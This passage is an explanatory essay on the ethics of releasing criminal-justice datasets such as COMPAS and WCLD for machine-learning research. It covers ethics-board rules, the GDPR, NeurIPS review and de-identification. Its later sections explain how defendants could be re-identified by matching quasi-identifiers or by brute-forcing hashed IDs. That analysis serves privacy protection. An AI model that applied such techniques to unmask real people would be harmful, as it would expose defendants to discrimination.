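# Releasing Criminal-Justice Datasets for Machine-Learning Research: Ethics Review, Intended-Use Statements and the Case Against Release

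## What these datasets contain and what responsible release involves

A criminal-justice dataset is a file of records about people whom police stopped or arrested, prosecutors charged, or courts convicted and imprisoned. Police forces, courts and prisons create these records in their daily work. Researchers gather and clean them, then publish the result so that others can study how judges sentence, how well software predicts new offences, and whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Anyone who downloads the file can also use it to build a crime-prediction tool, perhaps of the kind its publishers meant to criticise. Responsible release means trying to keep the data useful for research while limiting harm to the people in it. It involves deciding whether to publish at all and, if so, what to remove, who may have the file and what to tell its users.

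### From police contact to a new offence

Each public dataset covers only part of the criminal-justice process. Zilka, Butcher and Weller (2022), in *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets*, described 30 datasets and placed them along a funnel-shaped pipeline. The wide end is all criminal activity, including offences that the police never learn of. Police learn of an offence when a victim or bystander reports it, or when they discover it through stops, searches and sting operations. To study the offences police don't learn of, researchers depend on surveys such as the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which about 240,000 people say whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police.

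When an officer stops and searches a driver, the stop may leave its own record. The Stanford Open Policing Project holds more than 200 million such records, many of them with the reason for the stop, the driver's demographic details and the outcome. If the officer finds drugs, the police agency also records an incident, and an arrest may follow. What counts as an arrest depends on the definition. *2025 Wisconsin Act 45*, the Wisconsin Department of Justice's guide to a public dashboard of criminal cases, defines it as police booking a person and sending fingerprints to the state's criminal-history repository. One arrest can carry several arrest charges, which reflect the laws police believe the person broke. The district attorney then decides which charges to file with the court. These may differ from the arrest charges, and they can change again while the case is open.

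Between charge and trial, a judge or magistrate releases the driver outright, sets bail or orders detention. A driver who cannot raise the bail stays in jail. The Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project followed 22,986 adults facing charges from October 2017 through this stage and recorded 700 variables on each. The case ends in a disposition, such as a conviction, an acquittal or a dismissal. After a conviction, the judge may impose custody (in jail for terms under 12 months, otherwise in prison), probation, a fine, a caution or some combination. Court files hold the charges, the disposition and the sentence. JUSTFAIR, a database of more than 570,000 federal sentencing decisions, also identifies the judge. Prisons provide records and surveys of inmates. If the driver offends again after release and the police find out, the sequence starts over.

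Some people leave the criminal-justice process at every stage, so the stage at which a dataset begins determines who is in it. A file of arrests includes people who were never convicted, such as those whose cases a judge dismissed, and a file of convictions leaves them out. Joining the files would help, but Zilka and colleagues found no two that researchers could link record by record. The national police data on incidents contain no personal identifier, so researchers can't use them to study repeat offending. Of the four datasets on charges and court cases for which their survey gives details, only the Virginia file and the COMPAS data report what happened to people afterwards.

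Recidivism, the usual name for that later outcome, is a recorded return to crime within a set period, measured by a new arrest, charge or conviction. The measure varies from place to place. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes an algorithm that turns Catalonia's legal rules on repeat offending into labels for about 17,500 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, reoffend or miss court. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), which made one of these instruments famous, American officials consult such scores at every stage where they decide on someone's freedom, starting with setting bail.

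### The COMPAS data

That instrument was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. It derives its scores from 137 questions, answered either by the defendant or from the criminal record. ProPublica, an American news organisation, noted that none of the questions asks about race. Four of its journalists wanted to know how accurate the scores were and whether they were biased against certain groups. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains that they chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws.

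The county sheriff's office gave ProPublica the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They matched these people by first name, last name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's website, and added jail and prison records. For most of the analysis, recidivism meant a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants, and the finding set off a long dispute.

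The journalists also put their data and code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* lists the contents of the main database as criminal history, jail and prison time, demographics and risk scores. A later description of the file, Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, records that it also contains the defendants' names and that ProPublica specified no licence.

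ProPublica had made the file for a single audit. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether models treat groups of people equitably, turned it into a benchmark, a shared test file on which they compare methods. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) called it "perhaps the most widely used dataset" in the field. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, screened 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found the COMPAS data in 81 of them, second only to Adult, a census file, with 118. They attribute its popularity to factors that have little to do with criminal justice: an influential article made the file famous, and researchers then had an incentive to test new ideas where others had tested theirs. The data also came from a real human process, included race and sex, and showed differences in recidivism between groups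 for fairness methods to work on.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, complained that studies still commonly rely on Adult, the COMPAS data and a German credit file. Their own collection of 44 datasets, FairGround, nonetheless includes three versions of the COMPAS data, with 11,757, 6,172 and 4,743 rows, and a question mark in the licence column. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (May 2026) described the data as a widely used benchmark and tested on it. *Recourse* here means telling people what they could change to get a different decision from a model. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (November 2026) took all three versions from FairGround. Ten years after an audit of one county's jail bookings, researchers still use the records of the people in it to test methods that often have no connection with bail or sentencing.

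### WCLD

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023), a team at ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford, built WCLD as a larger replacement for the COMPAS data. They objected that the COMPAS data came from one county and two years, included almost no one who was neither black nor white, and had no information on judges. The records in WCLD come from Wisconsin's circuit courts, which publish case summaries on a website that anyone can search and sell automated access to the same records. In May 2020 the team paid $12,500 for a 12-month subscription. The paper, *WCLD*, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

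The subscription yielded around 11 million records from 1970 to 2020, of which about 2.5 million were criminal. Ash and colleagues linked each defendant's cases by name and date of birth, as ProPublica had done, so that they could count earlier offences and look for later ones. They used records from before 2000 only to count prior offences because those records were sparse. They dropped cases that ended after 2018 because the records stopped too soon to allow two years of follow-up. They also removed dismissed cases and defendants with no usable entry for sex or race. The rows in WCLD are therefore convictions, whereas many people in the COMPAS data from Broward County had only been arrested and scored.

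The remaining data has 1,476,967 rows, one for each case. The main columns give the defendant's sex, race, age at judgment and age at first offence, the type and severity of the charge, earlier offences and sentences, and the outcome of the present case, including detention, probation and sentence length. Misdemeanours make up 43% of the cases, felonies 32% and criminal traffic offences 25%. Nine more columns use 2010 census figures to describe the defendant's neighbourhood, including median household income and the share of residents eligible for food stamps. The team removed names, addresses, dates of birth and case numbers, and replaced judges, counties and postal areas with codes.

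Three columns record recidivism. Two cover any new offence, with different rules for defendants who received long sentences, and one covers violent offences. The team mainly used a version based on whether Wisconsin's court records show a new offence within two years of judgment, which they do in 42% of cases with an available outcome.

| Racial group in the official record | WCLD cases | Share of WCLD | People in the COMPAS two-year file |
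|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 964,922 | 65.33% | 2,103 |
| Black | 333,036 | 22.55% | 3,175 |
| Hispanic | 101,607 | 6.88% | 509 |
| Native American | 63,862 | 4.32% | 11 |
| Asian | 13,540 | 0.92% | 31 |
| Other | none | none | 343 |
| Total | 1,476,967 | 100% | 6,172 |

The gain is clearest in the lower rows. Eleven people are too few to estimate an error rate for Native American defendants, who have the highest recorded recidivism of any group in WCLD. The groups' shares of WCLD do not resemble their shares of the state's population. *Cross Examination*, a review of Wisconsin's justice system by Peterangelo, Tisdel and colleagues (2026), reports that non-Hispanic Black residents made up 5.5% of the state's population in 2000 and 5.8% in 2023. Their share of WCLD is about four times as large. Part of that gap may come from counting cases, because a person with four convictions fills four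 rows. These columns cannot show how much of the remainder reflects offending and how much reflects policing and prosecution.

Ash and colleagues say WCLD is intended for academic research on algorithmic fairness, and they welcome work on other questions, such as differences between judges or the process of sentencing. They exclude every use outside academic research. They write that the recidivism column is included to help researchers examine the limits of prediction and any room for improvement.

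### From records to release

Criminal-justice data differ from an ordinary benchmark such as Adult, the census file, whose subjects agreed to answer a survey and described themselves. Nobody can opt out of routine police and court records or refuse their use by third parties, as Zilka and colleagues point out. A criminal record also does lasting damage to a person's prospects, and Wisconsin's court website has a notice telling employers that rejecting an applicant because of one may break the law. Officials supply the labels. Police decide whom to arrest, prosecutors decide what to charge, and the race field holds "subjective information generally provided by the agency that filed the case", according to the Wisconsin Court System (2022) subscription agreement. Finally, the state has both the power and a motive to act on a model trained with such data, so the model's errors could keep someone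 in prison. Catalonia's justice department already uses its own risk assessment instrument, RisCanvi, in its prisons.

A release that takes these differences seriously proceeds in roughly the following order.

1. The researchers decide whether the file should exist. They ask which question it would answer that existing or simulated data cannot, and who else might want it.
2. They seek outside review, ideally before they collect anything. An ethics board is a university or hospital committee that reviews research on people; in the United States its name is institutional review board, or IRB. WCLD went through no formal institutional review.
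3. They reduce the records to what the research needs and protect identities. Sometimes totals are enough. The dashboard of the Wisconsin DOJ draws on the same court interface as WCLD but shows only aggregated cases, as a 2025 state law requires.
4. They choose who gets the file, from anyone with a browser to named applicants who accept conditions. WCLD asks users to acknowledge that the data are for research only.
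5. They write a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how it should be used. The original template has more than fifty questions. Zilka and colleagues adapted it for criminal justice, asking for instance whether the people concerned had reported the information themselves, and completed it for 15 datasets.
6. Within that documentation they draft an intended-use statement, which lists the uses the dataset was made for and those it should not be put to, and a limitation statement on what the data cannot show and why.
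7. They attach a licence and publish. WCLD's licence, a standard Creative Commons one, forbids commercial use.
8. They maintain the file for as long as people use it. Courts correct and seal records after publication, and someone has to decide whether the published copy should change or come down. ProPublica has not updated the COMPAS data since 2017.

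## Who reviews such a dataset, and what the review can decide

No ethics board reviewed WCLD. If its makers had worked at an American university on a federal grant, they could probably have avoided a full review, because the American rules place few requirements on research that uses public records. The next people who could have objected were the NeurIPS reviewers, who read the paper more than two years after the team finished collecting the data.

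### When court records count as research on people

American ethics boards work under the Common Rule, a policy shared by many federal agencies for protecting people in research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 45 CFR 46. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, and it must explain a refusal in writing. One experienced member may approve low-risk work, but only the full board can refuse a project.

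The rule covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, including work abroad. It does not cover research that a university funds itself, though another law or the university's own policy may require review.

Research, for this purpose, is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Journalism that focuses directly on the individuals it collects information about does not count. ProPublica's profiles of named defendants fit that exclusion well. Its statistical audit of COMPAS fits less clearly, which would matter only if a federal agency had supported or regulated the work. The rule also excludes the analysis of records by or for a criminal-justice agency, if the law authorises it and the purpose is solely criminal justice. An academic may therefore have to apply to a board to study the errors of a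 risk assessment instrument, even though a corrections department may not have to apply to build one from the same court files.

A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or intervening in their life, as in an interview or a drug trial. They are also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them. Only the second condition matters for a file of court records, because compiling one doesn't involve interviewing defendants.

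Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who it describes. The records that Ash's team bought from the Wisconsin courts carried names, addresses and dates of birth, so they are clearly identifiable. It is harder to say whether they are private. Private information covers behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. It also covers what people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. A conviction in open court that the state then posts on a searchable website does not fit either description well. If a board decides that the records are not private, the defendants are not human subjects and the Common Rule does not apply to the research.

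### The exemption for public records

A board could instead consider the records private, because a defendant convicted of shoplifting at 19 may reasonably feel that the matter is private 20 years later, even if the court's website still shows it. The researchers would then turn to the exemption for secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. Under that exemption, they need neither consent nor board approval if the identifiable information is publicly available.

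The rule's definitions do not include "publicly available", so universities have written their own. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) applies the term to data that anyone can get without special qualifications, permissions or privileges, and gives data on sale to the public as an example. North Dakota State University's *Exemption Category 4* similarly includes government records that the public can request and commercial sources that require only a fee or registration. Under either definition, the Wisconsin subscription fee makes no difference, as long as the courts would sell the subscription to any customer.

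Some boards are stricter. According to Georgia Southern University's *How does the IRB view open records?*, files obtained under freedom-of-information laws are technically public but may still put their subjects at risk, and officials may have gathered them where people expected privacy. Researchers there need the board's approval before using such files as research data, and the board expects a plan for reducing the risk, such as removing identities. The same Wisconsin subscription might therefore be exempt at Johns Hopkins but need approval at Georgia Southern.

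I'd have to be a defendant's neighbour, with a name in mind, to learn much from one visit to the court website.

The usual test of public availability concerns only whether a member of the public could get the records, not what joining them reveals. A researcher who downloads the whole archive can learn far more by linking records than the separate records show, as WCLD's linked criminal histories and neighbourhood figures demonstrate. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) has a partial remedy in its *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, which tells researchers to contact its compliance office if they plan to merge public datasets and recognise that merging may make people easier to identify.

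Researchers can also claim the exemption if they record the information in a form that does not readily reveal identities and never contact or re-identify the people concerned. WCLD's published file resembles such a record, but its makers needed names and birth dates to link the cases, and they kept the raw records on ETH Zurich's secure servers. An American team in that position would do better to claim the exemption on the ground that the records are publicly available.

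Those who download WCLD can argue even more easily that they don't need ethics review. HHS guidance (2018) states that, under certain limited conditions, secondary research using only coded private information does not involve human subjects. Information is coded when a number or symbol replaces the name, as in WCLD. The records can therefore pass from the court to the dataset's makers and on to its users without any ethics board considering them.

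### Extra rules for people in custody

HHS has additional rules for research on prisoners because confinement may leave a person unable to refuse freely. HHS defines a prisoner as anyone involuntarily confined in a penal institution, including people awaiting arraignment, trial or sentencing. The definition therefore covers a defendant jailed before trial because he cannot raise bail.

A board that reviews such research must include a prisoner, or a prisoners' representative with suitable background and experience. Most of its other members must have no association with the prison. The project must also fit one of four permitted categories. The closest category for a recidivism dataset is the study of incarceration and criminal behaviour, which must involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience to the subjects. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations,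 still listed these categories in June 2026 (*§ 46.306 Permitted research involving prisoners*).

The exemption for public records covers research involving prisoners only when the research aims at a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally. *Research Involving Prisoners*, guidance from the National Institutes of Health, adds that prisoners must not be the focus of the study. A file like WCLD arguably meets that condition, since most of its cases are less serious than felonies and only about 8% lack a recidivism outcome because the defendant's sentence ran past 180 days. A file of one prison's inmates would not meet it. The Virginia pretrial data fall in between, because defendants who stayed in jail are hardly incidental to a study that compares them with those who went home.

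Boards have also struggled with the definition of a prisoner. The National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) reported that federal guidance seemed to include parolees but not probationers, and found clear confusion about the boundary. Court files contain both groups, along with people who were in jail when a clerk made the record but left many years ago. The definition is written for people who are currently confined.

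All these extra rules apply only to research that HHS conducts or supports, as eCFR's *§ 46.301 Applicability* confirms. The table shows how they apply to four projects, under the broad reading of "publicly available" that Johns Hopkins and North Dakota State use.

| Project | Common Rule | Public-records exemption | Prisoner rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCLD as made, with ETH Zurich's money | Does not apply | Not needed | Do not apply |
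| The same file, made with a grant from another participating federal agency | Applies if the records count as private | Available | Do not apply unless that agency has adopted them |
| The same file, made with an HHS grant | Applies if the records count as private | Available if prisoners are incidental | Apply if prisoners are not incidental |
| A file on one prison's inmates, made with an HHS grant | Applies if the records count as private | Not available | Apply |

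Even where the prisoner rules apply, they suit a clinical trial better than a dataset, because the people in a court-records file do not take part in a study. The review board must check that researchers select prisoners fairly, explain the study in language they understand and tell them that taking part will not affect their parole. These rules protect prisoners from a parole board that might reward or punish participation, but not from the use of a risk score trained on their files in parole decisions.

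### What a board may weigh

If a board did review a project like WCLD in full, the Common Rule would require it to find that the researchers had minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks were reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the plan protected privacy adequately. The board could tell the team to drop the neighbourhood columns or give ages in bands to reduce the chance of someone recognising a defendant.

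The board could not easily refuse approval on the grounds that a county might train a sentencing tool on the dataset. The rule instructs boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and gives effects on public policy as an example. Also, most of the people such a tool would harm are future defendants, who are not in the dataset and so are not its subjects.

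This restriction has a sensible purpose. A board with power to veto research for its political effects could block a study that embarrassed the police as easily as one that helped them, and a handful of people at a university have no particular authority over sentencing policy. The wording leaves some room for a board to argue that releasing a file is the researchers' own act, and that its foreseeable misuse is not a long-range effect of knowledge. But a board that reads its instructions in the ordinary way will examine the risk of exposure and not the risk that critics of criminal-justice data fear most.

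Regular board review may also end before a published dataset has its widest effects. Boards normally recheck approved research at least once a year, but the Common Rule drops that requirement once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise.

### European rules on conviction data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data in the European Union, whether or not researchers interact with the people the data describe. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) called it the best-known law of its kind and the current standard for best practice worldwide in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, a paper on responsible data use in language research. The regulation binds organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their data live. A university in Barcelona must therefore comply when it works with data on named defendants in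 Wisconsin.

Article 10 permits the processing of data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. Unlike the Common Rule, Article 10 makes no exception for records that are already public. The university in Barcelona would have to find a Spanish or EU law that authorises its research, and the terms might differ in another member state.

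The ban on private registers matters for a project like WCLD, whose makers hold named records from five decades of cases. Lawyers could disagree about whether a research copy of a foreign state's court archive is a comprehensive register, but an EU university would be wise to settle the question before downloading it. A smaller extract without names would raise fewer problems.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to have safeguards, especially to ensure that they use no more personal data than they need. If they can do the work with data that no longer identifies anyone, they must. Subject to these safeguards, EU or national law may relax some of people's rights over their data, such as the right to see it or object to its use. The GDPR also treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, so researchers are not barred from using a court record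 merely because the court made it for another reason.

Under these conditions, a data-protection officer reviewing a project like WCLD would probably have asked why the team needed the non-criminal records, which made up most of what it downloaded. The officer would also have wanted a date for deleting the names, whereas the WCLD datasheet says the raw data will stay on the institute's servers for as long as the research requires. The race column would have needed its own justification, because Article 9 gives special protection to data on racial origin.

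The GDPR allows personal data to be processed without consent on several grounds, including a task in the public interest. Rogers and colleagues summarise it more strictly, as requiring that people know about and consent to the use of their data, so consent would be less of an obstacle than their summary suggests. Researchers must normally tell people that they hold their data, but the GDPR excuses them where this would take disproportionate effort, as tracing hundreds of thousands of former defendants very likely would.

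Some national laws protect officials as well. Rogers and colleagues report that in France it is a crime, punishable by prison, to run automated analysis on legal decisions that identify judges or court clerks. A database like JUSTFAIR, which names American federal judges, would be hard to create there.

### How WCLD went without formal review

In the WCLD datasheet, Ash and colleagues answered the standard question about ethical review by saying that "no formal/institutional ethical review process was conducted" when they curated the dataset. They gave no reason, but the omission is easy to understand given the rules.

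The Common Rule did not apply to the researchers, because ETH Zurich funded the work and employed all five of them while they did it. Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data-protection law. The GDPR can apply to organisations outside the EU, chiefly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The researchers never met a defendant, and the records were already public under Wisconsin law. The datasheet does not address whether ETH Zurich's internal rules required a review.

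The team relied on its own judgement instead. Ash and colleagues were asked whether anyone had analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it, and replied that they had thought carefully and removed everything that could affect those people. They did not know whether the defendants had been told about the collection or had agreed to it, but presumed that defendants knew their cases were public.

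These answers are candid, and many dataset papers offer less. But the team that wanted to publish the data also judged the risk. An independent reader might have noticed that the team offered to give researchers, on request, the key to its codes for counties and postal areas. The team did not state in the paper who would decide on a request or what a researcher would have to promise, which a review board could have settled quickly.

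### Conference review at NeurIPS

A conference reviews a dataset when there is a paper to judge, and by then the data usually exist. Ash's team had finished collecting by February 2021 and published a study using parts of WCLD in 2022, a year before the dataset paper appeared at NeurIPS.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics requires authors to go through their institution's review process if researchers or a technical system interact directly with human participants. If the institution has no formal process, an informal equivalent is enough, such as a review by peers. Using court records involves no such interaction, so the requirement does not apply. It is narrower than the Common Rule, which also counts the use of identifiable private information as research on people.

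Other parts of the code cover such datasets, including public ones. Authors should expose as little identifiable information as possible. If they create a dataset about real people, they should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. They should attach a licence that states intended uses and limits, and avoid datasets whose creators have withdrawn them. NeurIPS also strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people certain rights, including liberty. Read literally, that would count against almost any file of convictions, because someone could use it to build a tool that keeps people in prison. Reviewers have to decide how likely such a use must be before it counts against a dataset.

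At the 2026 conference, dataset papers went to the Evaluations and Datasets track. The ordinary reviewers mostly judged the science, but they were also the first to look for ethical problems. They checked each dataset's Croissant RAI metadata, machine-readable fields that include known biases and intended uses. In its guidelines for the track, NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers to flag a paper for ethics review if it appeared to raise an issue under the code and they lacked the confidence to assess how serious the issue was or to suggest a remedy. It gave the example of a reviewer who could not tell whether a dataset had been collected in a way that respected privacy and consent. A reviewer who saw a clear problem with a clear solution was to put both in the ordinary review.

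The second condition saves the ethics reviewers' time for difficult cases, but it depends on ordinary reviewers recognizing what they don't know. A machine-learning specialist who believes that public records raise no privacy question will feel confident and not flag the paper.

Flagged papers went to volunteers. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers asked people to nominate themselves and read up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Authors could discuss their paper with reviewers only until 3 August, so an ethics review that arrived after that date could have left them no regular opportunity to reply.

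Ethics reviewers describe the risks they see and recommend ways to reduce them. For a court dataset, they might suggest removing a column or restricting access. Only the programme committee can accept or reject a paper, and it takes the reviewers' advice into account. NeurIPS says the process is not a punishment and that the committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. When it has done so, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

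For accepted papers, NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews and the discussion with the authors, without the reviewers' names, but it publishes the ethics review only if the authors choose to release it. It also does not publicly label papers that reviewers have flagged. This spares authors from suspicion over concerns that may prove unfounded, but someone deciding whether to use a criminal-justice dataset may read all the ordinary reviews and never learn that an ethics reviewer objected.

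Rejection also does not remove the data. NeurIPS requires authors to give reviewers access to a dataset when submitting the paper, so the file is normally already online, and the authors can leave it there whatever the committee decides. A conference can withhold its endorsement and the attention that comes with it. That loss matters to researchers who want others to adopt their benchmark, which gives the reviewers' recommendations some weight.

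### How far reviewers agree

Ethics reviewers do not apply a settled standard. NAACL, one of the main language-processing conferences, introduced ethics review in 2021, two years after researchers in the field published a model that predicted prison terms from Chinese court cases. Rogers and colleagues report that the first discussions afterwards revealed many disagreements, but they do not say how often reviewers differed.

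Reviewers differ partly because researchers in different fields weigh openness and privacy differently. Scientists need shared data to repeat each other's experiments, but sharing less protects privacy and helps avoid harm. Researchers who work with patient records tend to put privacy first, while those who build machine-learning methods tend to put repeatability first. The NeurIPS code contains the same conflict, since under it authors should both protect personal information and supply what others need to reproduce their results. Laws also vary between countries. Rogers and colleagues proposed a common checklist for data use, which would at least make reviewers consider the same points.

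University boards also disagree about whether projects using open records need review at all, which matters more than a dispute over a project's details. A research team can't choose its board, but a team with members at several universities may find that one requires approval and another does not.

Agreement among reviewers would not prove that review works, because they could all approve a harmful dataset in the belief that public records are harmless. To find out whether review works, someone would have to follow datasets afterwards and check whether the authors adopted the recommendations and whether harm followed. This is difficult for outsiders because, under NeurIPS's publication rule, they can read only the ethics reviews that authors were willing to release, and authors have more reason to release favourable ones.

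### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with a criminal-justice dataset on the desk, whether for a board or a conference, could begin with these questions.

1. Who has already reviewed the project, and when? If a board declared it exempt, did the board consider the linked file or only the public records behind it?
2. Why do the researchers need records about real people, and why this many?
3. How many of the people were in custody, and does the study depend on comparing them with others?
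4. Which law allows the researchers to hold conviction data in the country where they work?
5. What can a user learn from the joined file that a visitor to the court's website could not?
6. Who keeps the names and the keys to any codes, until when, and who decides on requests for them?
7. Who might use the file to make decisions about defendants, and what would stop them?
8. If the reviewer objects, will the authors change the file or only the paper?

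## Protecting identities and choosing who gets access

Removing names from a court file protects the defendants only if nobody can work out who they are. That is hard to guarantee in Wisconsin, because the original records, with names, remain on a public website.

Suppose a landlord knows that a tenant was convicted of drink-driving in a particular county, in a case filed in 2011, and that she was 44 when the court decided it. He can download WCLD and look for rows with that offence, year, age, sex and race. If only one row fits, he has re-identified her. The row also gives her earlier offences, her sentence and, in most cases, whether she offended again within two years.

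A company could re-identify everyone in the dataset at once by buying its own subscription to the court records, computing WCLD's columns for each named defendant and matching the results to the published rows. Ash and colleagues describe their method in detail and offer to share their database commands, which is good scientific practice but would also help the company.

The landlord could have found the conviction for free on the court website, and the tenant's other cases with some patience, so WCLD probably adds only a modest risk for most defendants. It saves a snooper the work of linking cases, it may still include a case the court has since taken down, and it lets anyone attach a predicted risk of reoffending to a real person.

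The risk also depends on how easily records can be copied in bulk. Abrams and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Governance Conflicts and Public Court Records*, compared California with Illinois, where many courts let people look up single cases online but prevent bulk collection. In California's Alpine County, which has 1,204 residents, outsiders must request records from the court. They interpret this as a recognition that removing names achieves little in such a small place. They also report that American immigration officers used CLEAR, a commercial database that is built partly from public records and includes many Californians without their consent.

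Wisconsin sells its court records in bulk, but the Wisconsin Court System's 2022 agreement requires subscribers to limit access to authorised people, accept audits and say who outside their organisation will see the data. WCLD's users need only acknowledge that the data are for research.

### What the two datasets leave in

ProPublica left the defendants' names in the COMPAS data, so anyone with the file can identify them. The names help people check how the journalists matched scores to court records, but the many researchers who test fairness methods on the file don't need them, since there is no reason to use a name in a model.

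WCLD omits names and other direct identifiers, along with the dates of events in each case. It also omits case numbers, because each one leads to a page on the court website. It replaces the county and postal area with codes, though researchers can request the key to the codes.

An attacker may be able to identify a defendant's postal area without the key, because few areas are likely to share all nine of the census figures that WCLD gives for the defendant's neighbourhood. Someone with the same 2010 census table could look up the combination and find the area, and usually the county too. Rounding the figures would make this harder, but Ash and colleagues do not mention doing so.

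The WCLD datasheet describes the dataset as "anonymized". The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, uses "de-identified" for data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without more information, and treats such data as equivalent to pseudonymised data. "De-identified" suits WCLD better, because the court website supplies the extra information.

### The defendant identifier

WCLD gives each defendant a code that shows which cases belong to the same person. Researchers need it, for instance, to keep one defendant's cases from appearing in both the training and test data. Ash and colleagues built the code from the names and birth dates they had used to link the cases.

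The safety of such a code depends on how the team produces it. One common method puts the name and birth date through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The formula is hard to reverse, but an attacker who guesses which one the team used can enter a neighbour's name and birth date, get the neighbour's code and find it in the file. An attacker who doesn't know the birth date can use a laptop to try every date in a fifty-year range, about 18,000 in all, in about a second. With the names and birth dates in the court records, the attacker could decode nearly the whole column.

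To keep outsiders from working out names from codes, the team can give each defendant a random number and lock away or destroy the list that connects numbers to names. The numbers must not follow alphabetical order or the order of the court's files, which would give clues to the names. Alternatively, the team can hash each name with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can compute the codes. This is convenient if the team plans to add cases later, because the same person will get the same code. But anyone who obtains the key can identify everyone, so it needs as much protection as the names.

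Ash and colleagues do not say which method they used. The datasheet lists the column as "new_id", which could describe either a newly assigned number or a hash. They could state the method in the datasheet without helping an attacker, since neither a random mapping nor a keyed hash depends on keeping the method secret.

Even a random ID number makes people easier to recognise, because it links their cases. Many men in Wisconsin have a disorderly conduct conviction from a case filed in 2008, but far fewer also have a burglary case from 2003 and a drink-driving case from 2015. Anyone who recognises a person in one of these three rows can use the number to find the other two.

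### How many people look alike in the file

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how often the landlord's search would return a single row, without anyone trying to identify a real defendant. Wisconsin has 72 counties, and WCLD covers 19 filing years, two sexes and five racial groups. If defendants' ages span about 50 years, the number of possible combinations is

72 × 19 × 2 × 5 × 50 = 684,000.

WCLD has 1,476,967 rows, or about two for each combination. Each racial group has 136,800 of the combinations, regardless of its size. The 13,540 rows for Asian defendants therefore average about 0.1 per combination, so at least nine in ten of those combinations are empty.

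Suppose the rows in each group fell at random into that group's combinations, with each combination equally likely. If a group averages *m* rows per combination, the chance that a given row is alone in its combination is about e^(−*m*). The table applies this formula to each group.

| Racial group in the official record | Rows | Average rows per combination | Share of rows with no match, if spread at random |
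|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 964,922 | 7.1 | 0.1% |
| Black | 333,036 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Hispanic | 101,607 | 0.74 | 48% |
| Native American | 63,862 | 0.47 | 63% |
| Asian | 13,540 | 0.10 | 91% |
| All | 1,476,967 | 2.2 | 9% |

Real cases are spread unevenly. Cities have far more of them than rural counties, and about half of the defendants are under 30, while only about 1% are over 60. Asian defendants probably cluster in a few counties and at young ages, so fewer than 91% of their rows would be unique. For white defendants, the even spread understates the share of unique rows. It gives them about seven rows per combination, but a 65-year-old white woman in a thinly populated county may well have no match. Older Asian defendants are even more exposed than the table suggests, because WCLD has only about 75 rows for Asian defendants over 60 across the whole state and all 19 years.

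The calculation also counts cases rather than people, so two rows with the same combination offer no protection if both belong to the same defendant. And it assumes that the attacker knows all five facts exactly, including which county the code stands for.

However, the calculation uses only five of WCLD's columns. The file also sorts cases into 154 combinations of case type and offence class. Including these gives about 105 million possible combinations, or 71 for every row, before the attacker considers earlier offences or sentence length. Many defendants with common offences would still look alike, but a rare offence could single out a defendant even in a large city.

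### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to make the categories coarser. The next table does this step by step for the five columns above. The grouping into eight regions is invented for illustration.

| Version of the file | Combinations | Average rows, all defendants | Average rows, Asian defendants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single ages, years and counties | 684,000 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Ages in ten five-year bands | 136,800 | 11 | 0.49 |
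| Also, filing years in four periods | 28,800 | 51 | 2.4 |
| Also, counties in eight regions | 3,200 | 462 | 21 |

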